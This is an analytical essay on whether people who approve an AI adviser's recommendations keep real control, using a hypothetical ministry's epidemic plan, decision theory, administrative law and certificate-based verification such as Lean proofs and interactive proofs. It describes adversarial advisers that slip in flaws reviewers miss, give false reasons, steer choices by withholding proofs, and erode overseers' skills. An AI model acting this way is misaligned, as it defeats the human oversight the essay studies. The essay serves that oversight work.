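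A combined test would be harder to evade. It would require that the official had a real chance of detecting serious flaws and that finding one would have changed the decision. A signature cannot show either. An organisation could check by occasionally slipping a recommendation with a known flaw into the official's work and seeing whether the official approves it, as long as someone removes it before it can do harm.

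### Oversight by people who know less

Courts and legislatures regularly oversee experts whose work they cannot fully judge. Nicholas Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks for lessons in US administrative law, the rules that govern public agencies. AI advisers raise two problems that agencies also raise: they may know more than their overseers, and they may drift from their original purpose. Congress creates agencies to handle specialised issues, so they usually know more about their fields than Congress or the courts do. They may drift, for example, because an industry gains too much influence over them.

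One way to manage delegation is to limit what an agency may decide. The US Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it hands over questions of major importance. Caputo suggests that people might similarly keep certain questions for themselves, such as how much risk from AI is acceptable or how armed forces may use autonomous AI. For example, a ministry could let its AI system schedule vaccine deliveries while officials decide which groups should receive the vaccine first.

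This helps if officials can understand the questions they still decide. Caputo proposes, for instance, that an AI system could research how capable a new AI model should be before it has to undergo thorough safety testing, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposed threshold. If that person cannot tell a good threshold from a dangerous one, the arrangement has the same weakness as the minister's approval.

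Courts also review how an agency reached its decision. Judges may be unable to tell whether a limit on a chemical is correct, but they can check whether the agency considered all the evidence and gave reasons. US courts call a demanding version of this "hard look" review. The agency must give its true reasons and may not invent better ones afterwards.

Reviewing the process would help the ministry more than signing off without a review. Officials who know little about vaccines could still notice that the system had ignored a trial, contradicted its own forecast or given no reason for step 212. Such a review would catch many careless mistakes and some dishonesty.

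It is much weaker against an adversarial adviser, which could cite every trial, give consistent reasons and still recommend the slow-acting formula. The rule about true reasons would matter most here, but it is also the hardest to enforce, because an AI system's stated reasons may differ from what produced its recommendation. Caputo hopes that researchers will be able to examine a model's internal workings and monitor its written reasoning, which might eventually reveal more about an AI system's reasons than courts can learn about an agency's. That is possible, but it would require much more reliable methods than today's.

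Public participation is another safeguard. US agencies generally have to publish proposed rules and consider comments from the people affected, who often know things the experts do not. Parents could have told the ministry that closing schools in one district would send families to the next, even if they understood nothing else in the plan.

Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and US law on these questions is changing. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers. It did not stop Congress or the courts from relying on agencies' expertise, and Caputo thinks relying on those who know more is often sensible. But courts can review an agency's decision and send it back, often before the damage is permanent. By contrast, a ministry that learns after five years that its vaccine was harmful can change its procedures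 for the next epidemic but cannot withdraw the doses already given.

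## How much control an adviser has compared with a delegate

The minister who approved the slow-acting vaccine had the right to refuse it. If premises 3 and 4 are true, that right made no difference, because the system controlled the choice as fully as it would have if she had delegated it. Philosophers and economists have identified some conditions under which an adviser and a delegate bring about the same result, and others under which they do not.

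### An adviser who shares the minister's values

*Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) defines deferring to an expert as preferring to let the expert's opinions settle any decision you might face. It compares this to giving someone power of attorney. The expert chooses for your benefit, so you can differ only in your beliefs.

They proved that this preference makes sense exactly when you totally trust the expert. The minister totally trusts an adviser if learning that the adviser expects some quantity to be at least t always leads her to expect at least t as well:

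E[X | adviser's expectation of X ≥ t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every threshold t

The quantity could be the number of lives a vaccine saves or the cost of closing schools. Its expectation here is the average of its possible values, weighted by how likely each is.

Suppose the minister does not totally trust the adviser. When she learns that it expects a vaccine to save at least 100 lives, she expects the vaccine to save only 90. She can choose either that vaccine or a treatment that will certainly save 99. If the adviser's estimates for the vaccine never fall between 99 and 100, it would pick the vaccine exactly when it expects at least 100 lives to be saved. She expects only 90 in those cases, so she would do better to choose for herself. If she does totally trust the adviser, then whenever it expects the vaccine to save at least as many lives as the treatment, she expects that too,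 and she is content with its choice. The proof is longer for more than two options, but the result is the same.

A minister could believe everything an AI system told her about single facts and still have reason not to let it choose for her. Dorst and colleagues describe a recipient who trusts an expert on every yes-or-no question about three possible situations. A gamble pays 29 in the first situation and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third. The recipient gives the three situations probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%, so she expects to lose 0.26 if she takes the gamble. The expert would accept it in all three situations, so if she let the expert choose, she would be taking a gamble she expects to lose money on.

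*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theorem with two possible states. In the ministry's case, these could be two strains of a virus, each with its own vaccine. The right vaccine is worth 1 and the wrong one is worth −1. The minister thinks the strains are equally likely, so either vaccine is worth 0 to her on average.

The system has more information. If the virus is strain A, the system gives strain A a probability of 80%, so vaccine A has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the system picks it. If the virus is strain B, the system gives strain B a probability of 90%, so vaccine B has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the system picks that. The system picks the right vaccine in both cases, so letting it choose is worth 1.

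A minister who only heard the recommendation would follow it and get the same result. The system's degree of control is 1 whether it advises or decides, as premise 4 requires, and she has no reason to regret it.

The two arrangements can differ if the adviser gives a forecast and leaves the choice to the person it advises. In another of Herrmann and colleagues' examples, someone can buy a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. She thinks the chance of rain is 50%. Her adviser will say either 60% or 40%, but she thinks it is so underconfident that 60% means certain rain and 40% means no rain. Whatever the ticket costs, letting the adviser decide is at least as good for her as deciding without it.

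She can do better still by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the adviser would never buy it, because its forecast never goes above 60%. She would buy it whenever she heard "60%" and make 10 cents. Deciding for herself can therefore help the recipient, provided she knows how to interpret the forecast. The ministry would need to know how often events happen when the system gives them a 93% chance.

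### An adviser with different values

Herrmann and colleagues then allowed the adviser's values to differ from the recipient's. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that the recipient should let the adviser choose in every decision problem only if she would agree with its preferences once she knew exactly what it believed and valued.

Delegating every possible decision to the system requires near-perfect alignment, meaning that its values match the minister's almost exactly. Even one disagreement can mean there is a decision she should not delegate. Suppose the system would rather save 1,000 lives with a programme that expands its own computing budget than 1,100 lives with one that does not. The minister should not let it choose between those two programmes. A ministry that uses the system only to schedule vaccine deliveries may never face that choice, so it can tolerate more disagreement.

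Even on a narrow question, better information does not always make up for different values. In one of the paper's examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, or leave it shut and get nothing. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob learns one value that the box does not contain. If he shared her values and decided for her, she would get about 2.33 on average. However, half the time Bob values whatever is in the box at 4 more than she does, and half the time at 3 less. If he decides for her, she therefore gets only about 1.92, so she should not delegate.

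Now suppose Bob only advises. When he recommends leaving the box shut, its average value is still 0.25, so Alice should open it anyway. She should also open it when he recommends opening it. Bob's degree of control is 0 as an adviser and would be 1 as a delegate, so premise 4 fails here. Alice can't check Bob's recommendations, but she knows enough about his values to see that the recommendations are not worth following.

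A delegate may also have more reach, Herrmann and colleagues' term for the actions available to an agent and the problems it can take on. A system acting for itself might negotiate with thousands of suppliers at once. If it only advised, ministry staff would have to negotiate at their own speed, and it would never recommend many of the options open to a delegate. So even an adviser whose every recommendation is approved can have less control than a delegate.

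### A wary minister

Alice ignores Bob completely, but a wary recipient can often learn something from a biased adviser. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) introduced the standard model of how this works, and course slides from Duke University (2025) set out its simplest case.

Suppose the northern district needs between 0 and 1 million doses of vaccine, with every number equally likely. An official from the north knows the number, but the minister who decides how many to send does not. The minister wants to send what the north needs, and the official always wants her to send 100,000 more than that. Each person's loss is the square of the difference, in millions of doses, between the number she sends and the number that person wants.

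The official cannot credibly report an exact number. If the minister believed him, he would add 100,000. If she subtracted 100,000 to correct for this, he would add 200,000, and so on.

He can credibly say something vaguer, such as whether the north needs more or less than 300,000 doses. The minister then sends the middle of the range he reports, which is 150,000 for "less" and 650,000 for "more". When the north needs exactly 300,000, he wants 400,000, which is 250,000 away from both shipments, so he likes them equally. When the north needs less than that, he prefers the smaller shipment, and when it needs more, he prefers the larger one, so he has no reason to lie. With a bias of this size, he can't credibly say anything more precise.

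The vagueness costs the minister accuracy. If she knows only that a number lies in a range of width w, and she picks the middle, her average squared error is w²/12. The need falls in the lower range 30% of the time and in the upper range 70% of the time, so her average loss is

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

If she delegated the decision, the official would always send 100,000 doses too many, and her loss would be 0.1² = 0.01. That is about a third of what she would lose by keeping the decision and discounting his advice.

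She could get the same benefit by promising to send whatever he recommended, but only if the promise were binding. Otherwise, once he asked for 500,000 doses, she would know that the north needed 400,000 and would send that instead. He would expect this and go back to being vague. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) mentions a related result, that a recipient does better if she can commit to letting an arbitrator decide based on the adviser's messages.

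Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegation beats communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the vaccine example, the result reverses when the official wants about 289,000 extra doses:

| Extra doses the official wants | Minister's loss if he advises | Minister's loss if he decides |
|---|---|---|
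| 50,000 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 100,000 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 200,000 | 0.061 | 0.04 |
| 250,000 | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 300,000 | 0.083 | 0.09 |

If she keeps the decision, her loss can't exceed 1/12, or about 0.083, because she can always ignore him and send 500,000 doses. If she delegates, her loss grows with the square of his bias, without limit. At a bias of 250,000, he can no longer tell her anything useful, but delegation is still slightly better because he would send more doses when the north needed more. Beyond a bias of about 289,000, she does better to ignore him than to delegate.

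In the model, the minister knows the official's bias, which Herrmann and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI systems. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system's bias is 100,000 doses and a 10% chance that it is a million. The average loss from delegating is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.109, which is greater than the loss from ignoring the system.

People do not always delegate when they should according to this kind of model. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which managers chose among three projects and only the workers knew which was best. Usually both sides wanted the same project, but sometimes their interests conflicted. Managers often kept the decision and relied on advice. This worked better than simpler theories predicted, because workers almost always told the truth when interests matched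 and distorted it mainly when they conflicted. The result is less reassuring for AI advice, because the rare conflicts could be the catastrophic cases.

### Decisions with only two answers

The northern official loses influence because the minister can send fewer doses than he wants. If she could only approve or reject his plan, she could not adjust it. Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen studied this kind of decision in *Accept or Reject?* (2014). In their model, a project is either good or bad, and an agent has some evidence about which. He gains more from a good project than the principal does, so he recommends some projects that she would reject if she could see his evidence.

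But she sees only the recommendation, and she cannot tell from it whether the evidence is strong or weak. If the strong cases outweigh the weak ones, she should approve everything he recommends, and the outcome is the same as under delegation. If his bias is so large that his recommendations are bad for her on average, she should ignore them, and keeping the decision is better than delegating it.

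The adviser's bias may have to be very large before the principal should stop approving his recommendations. Suppose 40% of projects are good, the principal gains 1 from a good project, and both she and the adviser lose 1 from a bad one. With the simple form of evidence that the paper often uses, she should keep approving his recommendations until he values a good project at more than six times what she does.

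The results change if the principal has evidence of her own. She can then reject a project when her evidence against it is strong, accept it when her evidence for it is strong, and follow the agent's advice only when her evidence is not strong either way. In the model, this is better for her than delegating.

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) draws the same contrast between decisions with a few options and those with a continuous range. It explains that any disagreement makes a principal willing to override her adviser when she can choose any point on a scale, as the minister can with doses. Premise 4 is therefore strongest for yes-or-no decisions by people with no evidence of their own. The ministry's plan includes both kinds of decision. The minister could shorten a school closure, but if other steps depend on its length, the safest change might be to reject the whole plan.

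### The powers a recipient keeps

Besides choosing how to respond to a recommendation, the minister can choose what to ask, refuse to act, wait, ask another adviser, or stop asking for advice.

A person who chooses the question can have control even if she follows every answer. *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015) describes a hypothetical car manufacturer whose American division studies customers' tastes and advises the European division on a new design. Headquarters decides how much of the study to devote to each market. If it chooses well, the European division follows the advice exactly, and the design is the same as if the American division had made the decision. Headquarters has still influenced the design by deciding what the study would cover.

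The recipient loses some of this influence if the adviser passes on its conclusions but withholds the evidence. Deimen and Szalay quote a 1958 passage in which the organisation theorists March and Simon call this "uncertainty absorption" and argue that people who do it hold much of the real discretion.

Controlling what an adviser learns can also make advice more useful. *Informational control and organizational design* finds that limiting the precision of an expert's information can make advice better than delegation, reversing Dessein's result. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), the expert chooses what to learn. An expert who makes the decision learns whatever serves his own interests. If he can only advise, the recipient will discount advice based on such information, so in some cases the expert has a reason to learn things that are equally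 useful to both of them. These incentives depend on the expert caring whether people follow his advice, so they may not work on an AI system.

Dessein found that keeping the power to veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. When an AI system's aims are unknown, the ministry needs to guard against an extreme conflict, so a veto may be worth having, but it helps only if the minister knows when to use it.

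Waiting lets her learn from events, such as a rise in infections after the first ten steps. Another adviser may reveal something the first one left out. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* (Ambrus, Baranovskyi and Kolb, 2021) shows that a second expert can help even if he is at least as biased as the first. But a second copy of the same AI system would probably share the first one's flaws.

Finally, the minister can stop asking the adviser. People can usually dismiss delegates too, so this difference is smaller than it looks. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top. The practical difference is that a delegate keeps going when nobody is paying attention. If the minister is ill for a week, an adviser's plan stops until she returns.

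### Urgency, competition and lost skill

Each of these powers can weaken even if the minister keeps every legal right. Suppose the epidemic is spreading fast, other countries are competing for the same supplies and following their own AI systems, and the ministry has relied on its system for ten years. The table gives a rough judgment of how each power would hold up:

| Power | Under urgency | Under competition | After staff lose their skills |
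|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Mostly survives, because asking takes little time | Survives, but a ministry that asks narrow questions may fall behind | Weakens, because staff no longer know what to ask |
| Refusing | Survives if a safe alternative is ready | Survives, but each refusal costs more | Survives legally, but refusals become guesses |
| Waiting | Disappears | Shrinks, because others buy the supplies first | Survives, but staff learn less from what they observe |
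| Asking another adviser | Survives if the second adviser is fast | Mostly survives, at the cost of some delay | Weakens, because staff cannot settle a disagreement |
| Ceasing to ask | Is too risky in the middle of an emergency | Becomes costly if others keep using AI | Disappears once nobody else can do the work |

Urgency does the most immediate damage, but it is temporary, and a ministry can prepare for it by choosing a fallback plan and a second adviser before an epidemic begins. Competition is harder for one ministry to escape alone, because other countries get the supplies while it takes time to check the advice. An agreement between countries to allow time for review would help all of them.

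Loss of skill is the most serious problem because it affects all five powers and is slow to reverse. The better the system's advice, the less reason staff have to practise making decisions without it. The ministry could require a team to plan for some small outbreaks without AI. Those plans would be worse, but the ministry would keep its ability to stop using the system.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar distinction for whole societies, between delegating decisions and permanently losing control. People who delegate may still have effective decision rights, ways to replace the system and institutions that can change the arrangement. The danger is that growing dependence removes those options until people have no realistic way to regain control.

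### One decision or many

According to Premise 3, whoever's output settles an outcome controls it, but who that is may depend on which outcome one considers. A driver who follows a navigation app at every junction gives it a degree of control of 1 over the turns. The app's control over where the journey ends is close to 0, because the driver chose the destination and can see on arrival whether the app got there.

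An adviser can also have little control over each decision but a lot of control over the combined result. Suppose an AI system advises a ministry on 101 research grants, each of which could go to a northern or a southern laboratory. Officials pick the north 60% of the time when the system recommends it and 40% of the time when the system recommends the south, so the system's degree of control over each grant is 0.2. But if it recommends the north every time, and the decisions are independent, there is about a 98% chance that the north will get most of the grants. If it always recommends the south, that chance is about 2%. So its degree of control over which region gets most of the grants is about 0.96.

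An official reviewing any one grant would find that the system had made little difference. Someone would have to examine all the grants together to notice the pattern, and officials would have to be willing to reverse it. A ministry therefore needs to measure control over the results it cares about as well as over individual approvals.

People's ability to correct a series of decisions also depends on what they can observe and undo. If the school closures the system recommends fail to reduce infections, officials will find out within weeks and can reopen the schools. Even if they approve every closure, they might still control the policy as a whole. They could not correct a decision to use the slow-acting vaccine in the same way.

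### The whispering earring

Scott Alexander's short story "The Whispering Earring" (2012) imagines an adviser that is always right, a magical earring that whispers in its wearer's ear. It first says that the wearer would be better off removing it. If the wearer ignores this advice, the earring never repeats it and begins to advise on other decisions.

The earring's advice is always better than what the wearer would have chosen alone, though not always the best possible, and it serves the wearer's own happiness. It covers important decisions at first, then smaller ones, such as what to eat for breakfast, and eventually the movement of individual muscles. Wearers become successful and well loved, and none is known to have regretted following the advice. After they die, the priests who prepare their bodies find that the parts of the brain used for higher thought have wasted away, while the parts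 that handle reflexes have grown. A visiting sage questions the earring for two hours, takes it off and recommends locking it away.

The earring never has the right to decide anything, but by the end it controls its wearer as completely as any delegate could. This supports premises 3 and 4. It also shows that an adviser can gain control without deception or bad aims, because each step towards control was good advice.

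By Dorst and colleagues' standard, a wearer seems to have every reason to hand over each decision. But the theorem compares two ways of making a decision and treats the person's own judgment as fixed, whereas in the story each decision to follow the earring leaves the wearer less able to make the next one. Someone could count this damage as part of the outcome, as the earring appears to do in its first piece of advice, the only advice its wearers reject.

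If only happiness matters, there is perhaps little wrong with the wearer's long and happy life. But many people also want to live by their own judgment, even if they make more mistakes, and they would lose that however good the advice was. The safety concern does not depend on that preference. A wearer who can no longer think independently has no protection if the earring ever starts to give bad advice. Readers know from the story that it won't, but a ministry has no such assurance about its AI system.

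### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported on November 25, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do this and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

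Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's distinction fits many ordinary cases. A passenger in a self-driving car hands over life-and-death decisions, but chooses the destination and can judge most of the journey by whether it ends safely. Regulators can also compare the car's crash record with that of human drivers. A system that governed society would also choose society's goals, and it might influence the people and institutions that are supposed to judge it.

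The ministry's plan is harder to classify. "End the epidemic" can be described as a task, but the plan's 400 steps determine which children miss school, who gets the vaccine first and what the government tells the public. A broad enough task requires many of the choices that people normally expect a government to make.

If ministers adopted an AI adviser's recommendations on taxes, policing and health without being able to judge them, the adviser would in effect be governing, even though humans signed every order. The phrase "humans in charge" could describe this arrangement or one in which ministers regularly find and reject bad advice, so agreeing on the phrase would settle little of the dispute.

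### Is undeclared authority worse?

Some critics argue that an adviser with unacknowledged control is more dangerous than an openly appointed delegate. When a ministry delegates a decision, it normally has to say what the delegate may decide, who will supervise it and who answers for mistakes. Nobody specifies these things for an adviser that officially decides nothing. The judges in the SCHUFA case worried about a similar gap in accountability.

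The laboratory experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof gives this argument some support. Managers who delegated could forbid some of the three projects. When the manager's and worker's interests conflicted, one project paid the manager only 10 points and the worker 120. In theory, a manager who delegates should forbid that project once the chance of conflict exceeds 30%, and leave the worker no real choice once it exceeds about 48%. The managers did set tighter limits as conflict became more likely. They had to think about what could go wrong before delegating, which a minister who slips into approving everything may never do.

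One good objection is that somebody is accountable for an adviser's mistakes, because the minister signed the plan and can lose her job over it. That gives her a reason to be careful, but fear of blame cannot help her find a flaw that none of her experts can see. It may even push her to follow the system, because a wrong decision is harder to defend if she rejected the system's advice.

Second, an adviser's authority is usually easier to take back than a delegate's. The minister can stop following its advice tomorrow without changing a law or cancelling a contract, and the system cannot act while she hesitates. A delegate may already have placed orders and made commitments, and other organisations may depend on its decisions. Declaring an arrangement also does not guarantee that anyone enforces its limits.

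The critics are right about a ministry that approves every recommendation on questions it cannot judge, and sets no limits on the system because it believes it is still making the decisions. That ministry would probably be safer if it openly delegated a few well-defined decisions. But it could also set limits while keeping its right to refuse. It could list the questions on which the system may advise, name the official responsible for each, and publish how often officials approved the system's recommendations and what they did to check them.

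## Recommendations that come with a checkable justification

The ministry could set a limit by refusing every recommendation without a certificate. It would then no longer need to work out the system's goals, because a certificate works equally well whoever supplies it.

Suppose someone needs to know whether 8,051 is a prime number, and the only available adviser is a known liar. The liar says it isn't, because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can do the multiplication in a minute. If it comes out right, 8,051 is not prime, whatever the liar hoped to gain. If the liar had offered 81 × 99 instead, the person would have got 8,019 and known that the justification was wrong.

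Some claims can come with a certificate that passes a check only if the claim is true. For example, an adviser can prove that a number is composite by supplying two smaller factors greater than 1, but even a superhuman adviser cannot do this for a prime. Checking the certificate therefore exposes every false claim of this kind, even if the adviser is adversarial. Careful reading gives no such guarantee, because an adversarial adviser can choose flaws that readers miss.

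In computer science, NP is the class of yes-or-no questions where a "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check quickly. One such question is whether the ministry's trucks can deliver vaccine to all 60 districts before it expires, and a timetable that works is the certificate. A "no" is often much harder to certify. To show that no timetable works, the adviser might have to rule out more timetables than anyone could list.

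### Questioning a stronger party

Interactive proofs can certify some of these harder answers. A weak verifier asks a powerful but untrustworthy prover a series of questions. The verifier makes some random choices that the prover cannot see.

Suppose the ministry's system claims that two unlabelled vials contain different compounds, but the ministry's own instruments cannot tell them apart. An official tosses a coin to decide which vial to put in the system's scanner, then asks the system which one it is. She repeats this with a new toss each round. The test works only if the system cannot see the coin. If the compounds differ and the system can detect the difference, it will be right every time. If they are identical, it can only guess, and its chance of being right k times in a row is (1/2)ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for 20 rounds. After 20 correct answers, the official can be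 almost certain that the compounds differ, even though she could not have established this herself and does not trust the system.

A verifier with limited computing time can use random questions like these to confirm the answer to any problem that a computer could solve with limited memory, however long the solution took. ("Limited" here means that the time or memory grows only moderately with the size of the problem.) Such problems include perfect play in generalised versions of many games. Without the randomness, the verifier could confirm only what an ordinary certificate could confirm. Some researchers hope that debate between AI systems can extend the idea to questions that nobody can state formally.

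### Releasing only the verdict

The forum post *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, proposed using these methods to get safe answers from a dangerous system. In the simplest version, people give a sealed-off AI a precisely stated theorem to prove. A program checks the proof and then discards it, so people learn only whether it was correct.

Discarding even a correct proof prevents the AI from influencing people through its choice of proof, since a theorem can have many. The verdict alone leaves the AI much less freedom, because it can get a true theorem confirmed or fail to, but it cannot get a false one confirmed.

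A commenter objected that the verdict would be of little practical use, because a "yes" to the ministry's description of the vaccine factory it needed would prove that a suitable design existed without revealing it. The author replied that people could recover the design by asking many questions. If designs were written as strings of 1,000 zeros and ones, they could ask whether any valid design starts with 0, fix the first digit according to the answer, and then do the same for each later digit. After about 1,000 questions, they would have the valid design that comes first in numerical order, and the AI could not influence which one that was. This method requires "no" answers to be certified as well as "yes" answers, so the full proposal relies on interactive proofs.

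The AI can still influence people by staying silent. For example, the ministry might ask whether there is a workable delivery schedule using supplier A. It gets no proof, so it asks about supplier B and gets one. Both schedules may have been possible, and the AI may have withheld the first proof because it preferred B. If the ministry always uses the first supplier for which it gets a proof, the AI's degree of control over the choice of supplier is 1, even though the AI never gave a false answer.

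The author thought this problem might be fatal to the proposal. People could write their questions in advance, so that an AI's silence would not change what they asked next, but they might not know enough to write useful ones. They could also give the same questions to several AIs and compare which questions each one left unanswered.

A more basic obstacle is that most questions people care about have no mathematical definition. The author thought the method clearly could prove theorems, produce software and hardware that meet a specification, and find weaknesses in existing software, but was less sure it could design molecular machines. The first three could make someone rich and powerful, but the author did not think they would be enough to stop others from building a dangerous AI.

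### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians already use certificates on a large scale. Many write proofs in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. Lean addresses what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result that others have published. According to De Moura's *Lean* (2026), people can rely on the checker because its trusted core is small and other programs can check the exported proofs independently. Lean's users therefore do not have to understand a proof or trust whoever wrote it.

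AI has made these certificates much cheaper. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model verify their own results. When OpenAI solved ten open problems earlier in 2026, each solution came with a Lean certificate, and the computing for all ten cost about $2,000, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

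On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. About 45% came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the formal mathematics blog Xena. A day later OpenAI took down three of the papers, because a sign error had undermined one paper's reasoning and a construction behind the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement.

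None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. If OpenAI had formalised the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected it. Even experts can easily overlook a wrong sign in a long calculation, but Lean checks every step by the same rules.

### Where the seeds came from

A certificate does not have to be a formal proof. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that computers use for digital signatures. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the "seed" number used to build each curve but did not explain where the seeds came from. Some people suspected that the NSA had chosen them to create a secret weakness.

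According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation for the NIST elliptic curve seeds was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke sentence, perhaps one asking for a raise. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the solution (*Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*), but nobody found the sentence because it didn't exist. In October 2026, a Claude model worked out in under half an hour that an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, had produced the seeds.

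Checking the answer did not require trusting Claude or Anthropic. Valsorda (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026) wrote his own version of the procedure and got the published seeds. For example, starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and taking the 1,842nd candidate reproduces the seed of the widely used P-256 curve. Each seed is 20 bytes long, with 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, so a match by luck is practically impossible.

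This match proves where the seeds came from, but a further argument is needed to show that the NSA could not have used them to hide a weakness. Two cryptographers had described a technique for hiding one that would have needed about 2⁷⁰ candidate seeds. Valsorda calculated that even if the agency could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, it would have had only about 2³⁰ options, or a billion. He allowed for 16 candidates because the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as the agency published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the rest.

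Claude's answer was therefore valuable advice that people could check, even though they had failed to find it themselves. Checking it was easier because the remaining argument was short and experts could follow it.

### What a proof leaves open

A Lean proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to judge whether it is the right statement. Xena illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. A natural way to write this in Lean uses Lean's number type ℕ, which includes zero. The formal statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

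This mistake would be noticed, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally restricted the theorem to even values of n, for instance, a proof could pass the checker without covering odd values.

An expert can spot such errors in two lines of code, but some statements depend on far more. Xena discusses a formal proof by the company Axiom of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions to understand. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the most complicated ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem could be proved from them, since a random mistake would probably have made it false. That is good evidence against accidental mistakes, but weaker evidence that an adviser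 didn't deliberately choose definitions it could prove something about.

Sometimes the adviser writes both the statement to be proved and the proof. Axiom's tool translates a question from ordinary language into Lean and then proves the translation, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A separate program checks the proof, but it cannot check whether the translation matches what the user meant.

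People can also misread what a certificate covers. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code confirmed the main result, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would have thought it did.

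The checker itself can have bugs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, two specialists bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-written proof would pass Lean's checks and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Both thought people should treat new definitions as warily as new axioms. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) supported a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warned that a hasty one would probably do lasting damage.

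Bugs in a checker are the easier problem to fix, because several independent checkers are unlikely to share the same bug. More checkers do not help if the wrong statement is being checked, because they will all correctly confirm that statement.

### A certificate for the 400-step plan

Suppose the ministry asks its system to prove that the epidemic plan is safe and effective. The formal statement might look like this:

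For every world w in W: infections(plan, w) ≤ L and harm(plan, w) ≤ H

Here W is the set of situations the country might be in, given what the ministry knows. L and H are the highest levels of infection and harm the ministry will accept. Once somebody has defined these terms, a computer can check a proof of the statement, however long it is.

The first problem is with W. Suppose each infected person infects 1.5 others on average. If closing schools cuts contacts by a fraction c, that number falls to 1.5 × (1 − c), and the epidemic shrinks if the result is below 1. The system can easily prove that infections will fall if c is greater than one third. With a 40% cut, each person infects 0.9 others. But if families respond by travelling to districts with open schools, the cut may be only 20%. Each person will then infect 1.2 others, and the epidemic will grow even though the proof is correct.

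The ministry could widen W to include worlds where families travel. It could also include worlds where the new vaccine damages organs after five years. But then the system could not prove that the plan is safe, even if it is, because no existing data rule those worlds out. A narrower W would make a proof possible, but the proof could miss the real danger. Better reasoning cannot solve this, because someone has to observe the missing fact.

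A proof about probabilities has the same weakness. The system could prove that its model gives the plan a 93% chance of success. This would show that it had done the calculation correctly, but the ministry would still have to decide whether to believe the model.

"Harm" is no easier to define. Officials could list deaths, side effects and lost school days, but that would protect people only from the harms listed. They would also have to choose L and H, and decide whether two lives saved in the south could offset a death in the north. Those are political choices, and a minister who let the system fill in the numbers would be handing it those choices.

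Parts of the plan are much easier to certify than the whole:

| Part of the plan | What a checker could confirm | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine deliveries | Every district gets its doses before they expire, and no truck is overloaded | Whether the travel times and storage figures are right |
| School closures | Infections fall if contacts drop by more than a third | Whether contacts will drop that much |
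| Vaccine formula | The molecule meets a list of chemical requirements | Whether the list rules out every serious harm |
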